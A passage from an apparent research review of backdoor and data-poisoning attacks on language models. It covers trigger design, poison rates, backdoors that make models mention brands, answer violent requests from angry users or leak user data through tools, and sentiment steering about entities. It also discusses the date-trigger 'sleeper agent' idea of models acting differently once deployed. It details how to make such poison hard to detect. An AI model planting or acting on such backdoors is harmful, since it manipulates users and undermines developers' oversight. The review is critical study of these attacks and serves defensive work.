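This attack doesn't flip any labels. A separate reward model still scored the edited Tesla answers higher on average than the rejected ones (59.5 against 55.3), so a search for wrong labels would probably miss them. A human reader might notice them. In one example, an answer to a question about comfortable trousers for boys brings up what Trump might wear on a casual day.

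Fu and colleagues define attack success as the share of triggered answers that mention the target, minus the share for a clean model. The average over the four targets ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Their stealth score is 100% minus the change in mentions on prompts without the trigger, and it averaged above 97% for every model but one.

That score is misleading for a brand that rarely comes up. Llama-3-8B scored 99.5% for Tesla, yet it mentioned Tesla in about 0.5% of its ordinary answers, roughly nine times as often as the clean model. The triggered answers were also less helpful. A judge found the clean Qwen-1.5-14B more helpful than the dataset's own chosen answers 58% of the time, but the version with the Trump backdoor only 26% of the time.

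The researchers then repeated the Tesla attack with other triggers:

| Trigger | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| "take a nap" | 84.5% | 95.6% |
| "think" | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| A row of dots | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| "please" | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| A typed smiley | 5.1% | 48.3% |

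The strongest triggers clash with the text around them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which clean pairs that contain the trigger counteract the poison. People often write "please" in ordinary requests, so the model learns from the clean data that the word has no special effect. They don't often write "Energy saving mode", so the clean data does little to counteract that trigger. The smiley and the dots fit this explanation less well, because neither looks like a natural part of most questions and their results differ widely between the two models.

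A second attack lowers the quality of answers instead of inserting a name. Fu and colleagues added the trigger "What do you think?" to 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and flipped their labels. To make the flips hard to spot, they picked pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality but differed in one respect, such as helpfulness. A reward model's helpfulness score for Llama-3-8B fell from 64 to 16 when the trigger was present. Across the 22 models, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

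### Model size, poison rate and training method

Attack success did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average attack success for inserting a name was 8%, 29%, 16%, 31%, 78% and 54% as the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67% at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 13 billion. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the default trigger, "What do you think?", is weak. With that trigger, Llama-3-8B looks far more resistant to the Tesla attack than Qwen-1.5-14B, but with "SUDO" the gap shrinks from 59 percentage points to 3. Some models that seem robust may just be slow to learn the default trigger.

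Results also varied by target within a single model. Fu and colleagues suggest this may depend on how often the clean model mentions the target, but their counts don't support this well. The clean Mistral model never mentioned Starbucks in 8,552 answers and mentioned Trump in 33, yet the Starbucks attack succeeded 86% of the time and the Trump attack 28%. A payload's rarity does not make the first DPO updates smaller, so there is little reason to expect a simple relationship.

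To study the poison rate, the researchers varied it from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the equation

$$\ln f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of triggered answers that mention the target, $r$ is the poisoned share of the preference pairs, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and target. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, $a$ is about 143 and $b$ about −7.41, so each extra percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplies $f$ by about four. At $r=0.03$ the equation gives 4.5%, close to the measured 5.7%.

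Fu and colleagues' equation implies nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it predicts that the share of answers mentioning Tesla rises from 0.06% to only 0.07%. It also can't hold over the whole range they tested, because for Llama-3-8B and Trump the predicted share passes 100% at a poison rate of about 2.7%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts about 6% at the poison rate used in the main experiment, but the model mentioned Tesla in 65% of answers. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, would make more sense.

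The researchers also ran the quality-lowering attack on Llama-2-7B with five training methods that learn directly from preference pairs. Average attack success was 30% for DPO and between 27% and 29% for three alternatives. One of those, rDPO, corrects for randomly flipped labels, but flips that all share a trigger are not random. Attack success was lowest, at 23%, for IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of rewarding an ever larger one. However, IPO isn't clearly better, because its poisoned model also differed more from a clean one on prompts without the trigger.

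Poisoning the SFT data had a much larger effect than any change of preference method. The average success rate for inserting a name rose from 4% to 86% for Phi-2, from 43% to 95% for Llama-3-8B and from 82% to 97% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Because the models, dataset and payload stayed the same, this is a cleaner comparison of SFT and DPO than the one in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, and it supports the same conclusion.

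### Paraphrases and fragments

A backdoor can respond to inputs that the attacker never used in training. Fu and colleagues tested six paraphrases of the trigger "What do you think?" on the backdoor that lowers helpfulness. On Llama-3-8B, the original trigger lowered helpfulness by 48 points, "What are your thoughts?" by 19 and "What's your opinion on this?" by 14. The other four paraphrases lowered it by between 2 and 8 points.

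Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether fragments of a trigger can set off a backdoor (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They used supervised fine-tuning to make models reply with a fixed hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, then tried random selections of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

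Fragments of an ordinary phrase seem to set off a backdoor much less often. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" changed a model's verdict on film reviews 99.2% of the time, but "seriously" alone did so only 20.9% of the time. Clean reviews probably contain "seriously" fairly often, so clean data would have taught the model to ignore it, whereas few ordinary prompts contain a vertical bar. The models and payloads also differed, so this is only a guess.

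*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also brought out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. Such results need a careful baseline, because many added words might appear to work as triggers if the poisoning has weakened the model's refusals in general.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, argues that models learn a trigger's meaning rather than its exact wording. One experiment fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on harmful answers to prompts that also told the model to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck". GPT-4o judged 17.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions to be badly misaligned when that instruction was present, and almost none when it was absent. The rate was 23.8% with a reworded instruction about a duck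 quacking and 15.0% with one that used "probably a duck". Rewording a different trigger, which told the model to put its answer between two tags, cut the rate from 21.8% to 10% or 11%.

These variations kept many of the original words, so either shared wording or shared meaning could explain the results. Testing an instruction to begin with an unrelated phrase would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

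### Years and versions absent from training

Dates give a clearer test because a model can respond to the order of the numbers. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt in the preference data. The year was 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned pairs, which made up 3% of the total. They then tested the trained models on years that were in neither group.

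Llama-3-8B and Qwen-1.5-14B both extended the backdoor to later years but not to earlier ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023. It fell to 27 for 2024 and 2025 and stayed low for the unseen years, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Qwen-1.5-14B's score fell further, from 63 to between 18 and 19 for all four later years.

The same experiment with version numbers gave a weaker result for Llama-3-8B. Its score was 63 for versions 0.6 to 0.9, 50 for version 1.1, and 56 for versions 1.3 and 1.4, which had not appeared in training. Qwen-1.5-14B's score again fell sharply and stayed low. Unlike in the year test, a model could sort unseen versions correctly by reading only the first digit, because every clean version began with 0 and every poisoned one with 1.

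Fu and colleagues took the idea of a date trigger from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Their training data paired later years with worse answers, and the models continued the pattern. Fu and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, the hypothesis that a model might behave well during training and differently once people are using it. The results support a more modest claim, because the models did not need to work out whether they were in training or have any reason to hide.

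### Anger as a trigger

Dutta and colleagues set out to build a backdoor triggered by a whole class of inputs, violent requests from angry users. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks about subjects such as work, sport and politics. Three people checked a sample and agreed that about 97% of it expressed anger. The attacker adds these remarks to violent prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and marks the more harmful answer as better.

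The attacker can't include every possible expression of anger, so the method selects representative ones. It sorts the remarks into clusters according to a language model's internal representation of them and takes the most central remark from each. The reasoning rests on an estimate of how much training on a poisoned pair $z$ changes the model's behaviour on a new pair $z'$:

$$I(z\to z')\;\propto\;\phi(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\phi(z)$$

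The vector $\phi(z)$ is the direction in the model's weights that most favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $H$ describes how strongly the clean data resists movement in each direction. A poisoned pair therefore has the most influence on new pairs that push the weights in the same direction, especially if the clean data resists that direction only weakly. If similar remarks push in similar directions, the effect of poisoning a central remark should carry over to remarks like it. The derivation assumes a very small amount of poison, so it is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting the results.

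GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were harmful, using 200 violent requests for each measurement. These are the harmful shares for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO. A "seen" trigger appeared in the poisoned data, and the unseen ones are all new angry remarks:

| Triggers in the poisoned data | 1% of pairs poisoned, seen | 1%, unseen anger | 10%, seen | 10%, unseen anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
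| One random angry remark | 67.3% | 49.1% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| Many random angry remarks | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Many selected angry remarks | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The attack used 100 different remarks at a poison rate of 1% and 2,000 at 10%. In tests on a smaller model, using more remarks than this weakened the attack because each one appeared too few times for the model to learn from it.

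The model in the "SUDO" row never saw an angry trigger in its poisoned data, yet it answered about half of the angry violent requests harmfully. This gives a baseline for harm unrelated to anger. The selected remarks added 24 percentage points to that baseline at a poison rate of 1% and 34 at 10%, while a single random remark added almost nothing. A single selected remark brought the harmful share to 60.7% at 1% poisoning and 66.1% at 10%, so one well-chosen remark can generalise on its own, though a varied set of selected remarks did better. With the varied set, the backdoor carried over to angry remarks on new subjects, where the harmful share was 71.8% at 1% poisoning and 86.9% at 10%. A version built on fear instead of anger gave similar results on two smaller models.

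It is much less clear that the backdoor stays inactive when users are calm. Dutta and colleagues report an "unintended harm rate" of 23.7% for the selected remarks at 1% poisoning, or about 47 harmful answers to 200 prompts. Only 50 of those prompts were violent requests without a trigger. The other 150 were ordinary helpful requests, some with an angry remark attached. Because the rate combines both groups, nearly all the harmful answers could have come from the 50 calm violent requests. A separate test provides some evidence against that reading. The researchers took violent requests that the model had refused and added up to three angry messages, after which the model complied 75% of the time.

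The attack also worked with PPO. At a poison rate of 1%, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent requests with unseen angry remarks, compared with 68.8% after DPO. This is surprising because Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the pairs for their backdoor to survive PPO. Both this study and Rando and Tramèr's main experiment also poisoned the SFT data. However, the two studies measured harm differently, and Dutta and colleagues give no harm rates for an unpoisoned model, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable.

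### Precision against reach

A precise trigger such as "SUDO" is easy for a model to learn and unlikely to come up in testing, but someone has to put it in the prompt. A broad trigger, such as a topic or mood, can appear in ordinary prompts without the attacker's help. It is harder to plant because clean training examples share the same topic or mood, and users who activate it by accident may notice and report it.

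An attacker can narrow a broad trigger by requiring several natural features at once. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent leak a user's data through its software tools. The trigger is a set of one to five everyday words from a particular field, all of which must appear somewhere in the request. Longer sets are triggered by accident less often and activate the backdoor more reliably. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes a related design that spreads several trigger words across different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to, so that no single word is enough.

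A trigger's features can also be a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that activates only when the text is about Harry Potter and has an obsessive tone. A plain question about the title of the fourth book does not set it off. When the researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, that question was the only text related to the backdoor.

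## Steering a model's sentiment about a chosen entity

An attacker can poison a chatbot's training data in two ways to change what it tells people about a company or politician. One is to make the entity the trigger, so that the model describes, say, the oil company Shell favorably or unfavorably when a user asks about it, but otherwise behaves normally. The other is to make the entity the payload, so that the model mentions Shell in answers to unrelated questions, such as how to bake bread.

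An attacker can slant a model's remarks about Shell by making Shell either the trigger or the payload. If Shell is the trigger, only users who ask about Shell get a slanted answer, and a tester who never asks finds nothing wrong. If Shell is the payload and there is no separate trigger, any user may see the remarks, as may the developer. An attacker can also hide such a payload behind an unrelated trigger, as in *PoisonBench*, where a stock question triggered the brand mentions.

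### The entity as trigger

The first experiments changed how a model reads text about the entity. Besides the iPhone attack, Wallace and colleagues made a sentiment classifier treat the title "James Bond: No Time to Die" as a sign of praise. They wrote negative sentences containing the title, labelled them positive, and replaced tokens one at a time until none of the title remained. At each step they looked for the replacement that would most increase the trained classifier's errors on sentences about the film. Fifty of these examples, in a training set of more than 67,000, made the classifier label 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

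Such an association can spread to tasks that the attacker never poisoned. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used ten datasets of about 500 examples each to train models to follow instructions. They spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the whole training set, across five of the datasets, then tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as detecting insults. A 3-billion-parameter model labelled as positive 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. An attack that gave the name a negative association instead had a success rate of 81%.

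Those poisoned examples carried false labels, which a careful inspector could find. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled examples, the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time. They searched for positive texts that mention James Bond repeatedly but that a clean model misclassifies as negative. Because the rest of such a text does little to predict its positive label, the model learns to associate the label with the name.

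In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) used "spinning" to describe an attack that can make a model write a flattering summary whenever a news article mentions a particular name. The summary can still be accurate by the usual measures, because an article has many acceptable summaries. A backdoored classifier, by contrast, has to give a wrong answer when triggered, because each input has only one correct answer.

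Their attacker controls the training and doesn't need to write any flattering summaries. A second model, a sentiment classifier whose weights stay fixed, judges the summaries instead. The classifier expects words, but a summariser in training produces a probability for every possible word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore gave the classifier an average of all word representations, weighted by those probabilities, so that its verdict could directly adjust the summariser's weights. The full loss is

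$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{spin}}(x^*)+\frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x^*)+(1-\alpha)\bar L_{\text{spin}}(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary article and $x^*$ is the same article with the trigger name inserted. $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the error against a reference summary, and $L_{\text{spin}}$ is high when the summary fails to sound positive. The last term, $\bar L_{\text{spin}}$, is high when the summary of an ordinary article fails to sound *negative*, which discourages the model from praising everything. The number $\alpha$ balances accuracy against spin, and $c$ reduces the weight of the terms in brackets.

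On BBC news articles, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the trigger was present. ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with the reference, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. On patents, 83.6% of the clean model's summaries were positive, compared with 91.7% of the spun model's summaries with the trigger and 44.3% without it. Most of the gap between the spun model's two figures came from making ordinary summaries less positive, which a developer could notice. The classifier also scores the tone of the whole text rather than the opinion expressed about the named entity, and one of the "positive" examples only calls an escaped lion "badass".

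Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, brought the idea to chatbots, using only poisoned SFT data. Their attacker chooses a set of prompts $X_t$, such as all questions about Joe Biden, and a hidden instruction $p$, such as one to describe Biden negatively. The poisoned model $M$ should then behave as

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{answer to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in X_t\\ \text{answer to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

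where $\oplus$ means adding the instruction to the prompt. To produce the poisoned data, the attacker asks another model questions about Biden with the instruction attached, then deletes the instruction and keeps the questions and answers.

The victim was Alpaca, a version of Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion parameters and about 52,000 SFT examples. Poisoning 52 of those examples (0.1%) raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. These are the results with 520 poisoned examples (1%):

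| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, after negative poisoning | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, after positive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the small positive shifts for Biden and OpenAI to the clean model already being positive about both, which left little room for an increase. The results for abortion support this explanation, since the clean model was positive about it only 35.5% of the time and positive poisoning shifted its sentiment more than negative poisoning did.

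The negative attack on Biden levelled off at about 45%, which is also the rate that the model that wrote the poisoned answers reached when the instruction was in its prompt. Some test questions are about plain facts, such as whose vice president Biden was, and leave little room for criticism. GPT-4's rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while its ratings on general questions barely changed.

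The poisoned examples had to be about the entity. When the researchers attached the same hidden instruction to random questions, as the AutoPoison attack does, only 10.5% of the answers about Biden were negative. Someone who searches the data for Biden's name can see the slanted answers, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) covertly steers sentiment towards entities such as Ronald Reagan through SFT data that seems only to teach a model to be concise.

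### The entity as payload

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of sentiment steering through preference data. Its attack uses no trigger, and the entity is the payload, meaning it is part of the output the attacker wants from the model. The study assumes an attacker who can add complete preference pairs to a public dataset but cannot control how a developer trains on it. The attacker might be a marketing team that wants a chatbot to praise its products or criticise a competitor's.

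The 24 attacks covered six entities (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), each with positive and negative sentiment on two datasets. The datasets were the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's preference data and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which takes its questions, answers and votes from Reddit. Google's PaLM 2 wrote each poisoned answer by rewriting a preferred answer to mention the entity with the chosen sentiment. In one example, advice on preventing wrinkles ends by praising Coca Cola for preventing thirst.

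Poisoned answers also entered the SFT data, because the developer in this set-up fine-tunes on the preferred answers before training the reward model. The poison rate therefore depends on which stage one counts:

| Dataset | Clean preference pairs | Poisoned pairs added | Poisoned pairs relative to clean pairs | Poisoned SFT answers relative to clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 43,835 | 2,000 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
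| SHP | 348,718 | 3,500 | 1.0% | 5.1% |

SHP's two percentages differ so much because the dataset has many pairs for each question, and the researchers used only one answer per question for SFT.

The reward model was Google's 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, and the language model was the 11-billion-parameter version. The researchers put the language model through three rounds of rejection sampling (which they call Best-of-N), keeping the best of 32 answers to each prompt.

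Baumgärtner and colleagues consider the poisoned answers hard to detect because they closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. Their examples make this doubtful for human readers, who would probably notice a vaccine advertisement in a recommendation for German bread. An automatic filter for unusual answers would have more difficulty.

### Teaching sentiment as well as mention

A preference for positive mentions of Shell can easily become a preference for any mention of Shell. To prevent this, the researchers used three kinds of poisoned pair. A small model of the reward shows what each one teaches. Suppose that an answer gains $a$ points for mentioning the entity, gains another $b$ if the tone is the one the attacker wants, and loses $b$ if the tone is the opposite. Ignoring other differences in quality, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is:

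| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference in score | Pairs added, Anthropic | Pairs added, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the entity in the wanted tone | Original rejected answer | $a+b$ | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Mentions the entity in the wanted tone | Mentions the entity in the opposite tone | $2b$ | 500 | 750 |
| Original rejected answer | Mentions the entity in the opposite tone | $b-a$ | 500 | 750 |

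Pairs of the first kind only require the sum $a+b$ to be large. Training can achieve this by raising $a$ alone, and a name is easier to recognise than a tone. The other two kinds are contrast pairs. In one, both answers mention the entity, so the name can't distinguish them and the reward model has to learn $b$. In the other, an ordinary rejected answer is preferred to one with an unwanted mention, which pushes $b$ above $a$ so that the unwanted mention scores lower than no mention.

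An experiment on Anthropic's data shows how much the contrast pairs mattered. The percentages are averages over the twelve attacks on that dataset:

| Training data for the reward model | Prefers a wanted mention to the original preferred answer | Prefers the original preferred answer to an unwanted mention |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| 1,000 poisoned pairs, no contrast pairs | 99.6% | 0.6% |
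| 1,000 poisoned pairs, half of them contrast pairs | 86.2% | 20.6% |
| 2,000 poisoned pairs, half of them contrast pairs | 87.8% | 78.7% |

Without contrast pairs, the reward model almost always preferred responses that mentioned the entity, even hostile ones when the attacker wanted praise. Halving the full set of poisoned pairs barely affected its preference for mentions with the wanted sentiment, but removed most of its tendency to reject mentions with an unwanted one. On this dataset at least, it took more data to teach the reward model the chosen sentiment than to teach it to favour mentions of the entity.

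The contrast pairs did not always work. On SHP, the reward model poisoned in favour of Pfizer still scored a hostile mention above the original preferred answer about 65% of the time. Yet 99.5% of the final language model's answers mentioned Pfizer favourably. The poisoned SFT data contained only favourable mentions, so the language model probably wrote few hostile ones for the reward model to choose.

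Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned the entity itself by swapping it for a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. The average preference for the mention fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on Anthropic's data and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. These drops support their conclusion that the reward model is sensitive to the entity, but competitors also received much of the benefit. On Anthropic's data, a clean reward model favoured the original mentions only 22.2% of the time, while the model poisoned to favour Coca Cola favoured Pepsi in 86.4% of pairs.

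### From occasional mentions to nearly every answer

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions of the entity with the intended sentiment became more common over the three rounds and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers at the end. By that standard, 11 of the 12 positive attacks and 7 of the 12 negative ones succeeded. In ten of the positive attacks, more than 93% of the top-ranked answers ended up praising the entity, whatever the question was about.

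Selection can turn a small number of mentions into a large one. If a share $p$ of the model's answers mention the entity and the reward model always picks such an answer when there is one, the share of selected answers that mention it is

$$q=1-(1-p)^{32}$$

When 5% of answers mention the entity, about 81% of the answers selected from sets of 32 do. The language model then trains on those answers, so in the next round nearly every set will contain a mention. When only 0.6% of answers mention the entity, about 18% of the selected answers do after one round. For the hypothetical harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the share would be 0.3%. The poisoned SFT data therefore matters a great deal, because it makes the payload common enough to appear in many of the sets.

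The researchers identify two thresholds. Successful attacks had a reward model that preferred the wanted mention to the original preferred answer in at least 82.8% of pairs, with one exception. And every attack worked if the language model mentioned the entity in the wanted tone more than 5.3% of the time after SFT. These six attacks show how far the thresholds can be trusted:

| Attack | Reward model prefers the wanted mention | Wanted mentions after SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
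|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive, Anthropic | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Coca Cola, positive, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Antifa, negative, Anthropic | 82.8% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| Coca Cola, negative, Anthropic | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Shell, negative, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Pfizer, negative, Anthropic | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

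The first two attacks began with nearly the same figures, but one took over almost every answer and the other failed. Three of the six failed attacks had a reward model above the first threshold, and six successful attacks started below the second. The researchers derived both thresholds from the same 24 attacks, so another model or dataset could easily have different ones.

The formula assumes that the reward model always picks a mention, but even a strong reward model can fail to do so, because the mention has to outscore every other answer in the set. If the comparisons were independent, an answer with a 94% chance of winning each one would beat all 31 rivals only 15% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, since a very good answer tends to win all of them, but the calculation shows why a high score on pairs is not enough. The measured figures can't test the formula precisely,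 because the paper describes the early ones as shares of sampled answers in one place and as shares of top-ranked answers in another.

The dataset also mattered. Of the attacks that started at or below 5.3%, five of seven worked on Anthropic's data but only one of five worked on SHP. Anthropic's data had more than four times SHP's share of poisoned preference pairs, although SHP had more poisoned pairs in total. The datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters more.

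Negative attacks started out weaker than positive ones. On both datasets, the language model usually wrote fewer hostile mentions than friendly ones after SFT, even though the poisoned data contained equal numbers of each. FLAN-T5 may have been biased against inserting hostile remarks into otherwise helpful answers. On Anthropic's data, the reward model also learned the negative preference less well than the positive one.

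Baumgärtner and colleagues did not run an attack that poisoned only the reward model's data, but they partly tested the reverse by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. After SFT and the first round, the clean model selected few answers that mentioned the entity. It selected such answers often only once most of the available answers mentioned the entity. They did not continue training on the clean model's choices, though doing so might have kept the mentions from becoming so common.

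An annotator who just labels finished answers could favour a brand only when the model happened to mention it. The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice. A chatbot that praised Pfizer in nearly every answer would not stay in use for long, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might want mentions only on certain prompts.

### When the attacker trains the model

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* again uses the entity as the trigger, and assumes an attacker who builds the model and can poison any amount of the training data. The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the same three topics as Yan and colleagues. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13.

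The study compares three attacks triggered by the topic with two triggered by specific words. CBA requires several trigger words at once, and EmbedX changes the model's internal representation of ordinary words so that they switch on the backdoor. These are the scores after training for negative bias:

| Method | Trigger | Abortion, 5% poisoned | Biden, 5% | OpenAI, 5% | Abortion, 100% poisoned | Biden, 100% | OpenAI, 100% |
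|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The paper concludes that topic triggers are generally better at inducing negative bias, but this advantage comes largely from virtual prompt injection, which is itself a form of SFT. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned answers for virtual prompt injection, whereas the attacked model wrote them for the methods labelled SFT and DPO. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's answers were better training data. Those answers may also have been more hostile, since Llama 2's chat models are cautious.

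The most striking DPO result, 0.61 for Biden, probably doesn't reflect a working backdoor. That model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The Biden model trained on 100% poisoned data scored only 0.19. For the other two topics, DPO did slightly better than SFT when 5% of the data was poisoned, while SFT did better at 100%.

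Positive bias hardly appeared. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model's. But the scale runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so it detects praise poorly. A neutral answer and a glowing one can both score close to 0. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly, and their attack more than doubled the share of such answers on abortion.

The researchers' second explanation for the weak positive results is that the clean model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones. For Biden, the positive answers had a perplexity of 7.24, compared with 5.39 for the negative answers. This explanation is less convincing, because SFT pushes hardest on improbable answers and DPO initially gives every pair the same weight. A lack of room for improvement fits the evidence better, and it also explains why positive attacks were easier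 in *Best-of-Venom*. A chatbot asked about Biden may already be complimentary, but one asked about bread almost never mentions Pfizer, which leaves an attacker much more room to add favourable mentions.

The study also tested two defences. CROW fine-tunes a suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. It left virtual prompt injection largely intact (the average negative score was 0.37 before and 0.39 after) and cut the MMLU scores of the SFT and DPO models to about 0.3. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with a clean model's and replaces those that look suspicious. It brought every negative score down to between 0.11 and 0.19 without noticeably reducing MMLU scores. However, it needs two models in memory, and the clean one in these tests was the model the attacker had started from, so a defender who had it could use it instead of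 the suspect model.

Few of these results apply to an annotator. Those at 33% poisoning and above apply to a dishonest developer, and even the 5% results assume an attacker who writes the biased answers and chooses the training settings. The closest match to an annotator's attack is DPO at 5%, where the score rose from 0.13 to 0.17 for abortion and to 0.20 for OpenAI. The clean training data also contained nothing about the chosen topic, whereas a real preference dataset would include honest labels that counteract the attacker's.

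### Brand preferences without an attacker

Preference training can unintentionally change which brands a model recommends. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that language models usually say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but recommend Brooks when asked for advice. Across 102 models, the most commonly recommended brand differed from the most commonly named one in 26 of 42 product categories.

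To find where this comes from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. SFT mostly left the choice of brand unchanged. During DPO, the probability of choosing the commonly recommended brand over the commonly named one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the preference data contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs used for one of the models, the chosen answer named the commonly recommended brand in a recommendation only three times.

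Parikh suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their own brand preferences. GPT-4o had rated all the answers for Tulu 3, one of the three models. When GPT-4o recommended a different brand from Tulu's original favourite, DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 percentage points (uncertainty range 2 to 14). The evidence is limited because Parikh had to query a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. In another of the models, the brands named in written answers changed during later reinforcement learning, not during DPO.

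If the explanation is right, whoever chooses the judging model can influence which companies a chatbot recommends, and searching the preference data for brand names would not reveal the influence. Parikh did not test whether someone could deliberately use this to favour a particular company.

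## Why narrow training data can cause broad changes

In Parikh's study, DPO changed which brands a model recommended, although the preference data contained almost no brand recommendations. Researchers have found other cases in which training on one narrow kind of example changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. An attacker could use this to plant a payload that appears in no training example, so an inspector who searched the data for it would find nothing.

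There are three main explanations, and they overlap.

According to the *feature* explanation, a model already has general features, such as "comply with the request" or "favour this company". Strengthening one of them may fit the examples with less change to the model than learning each case separately. Behaviour should then change wherever that feature matters and nowhere else. If poisoned pairs about murder strengthen compliance, the model should also comply with requests about fraud, but its opinion of historical figures should stay the same.

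According to the *persona* explanation, a model learns during pretraining to continue text by many kinds of writer. Fine-tuning then makes it write more like whoever would plausibly have produced the examples, so it also takes on that person's other traits. If this is right, otherwise unrelated traits should change together when they belong to the same kind of person. Changing the apparent motive behind the examples should also change the outcome, even if the answers stay the same.

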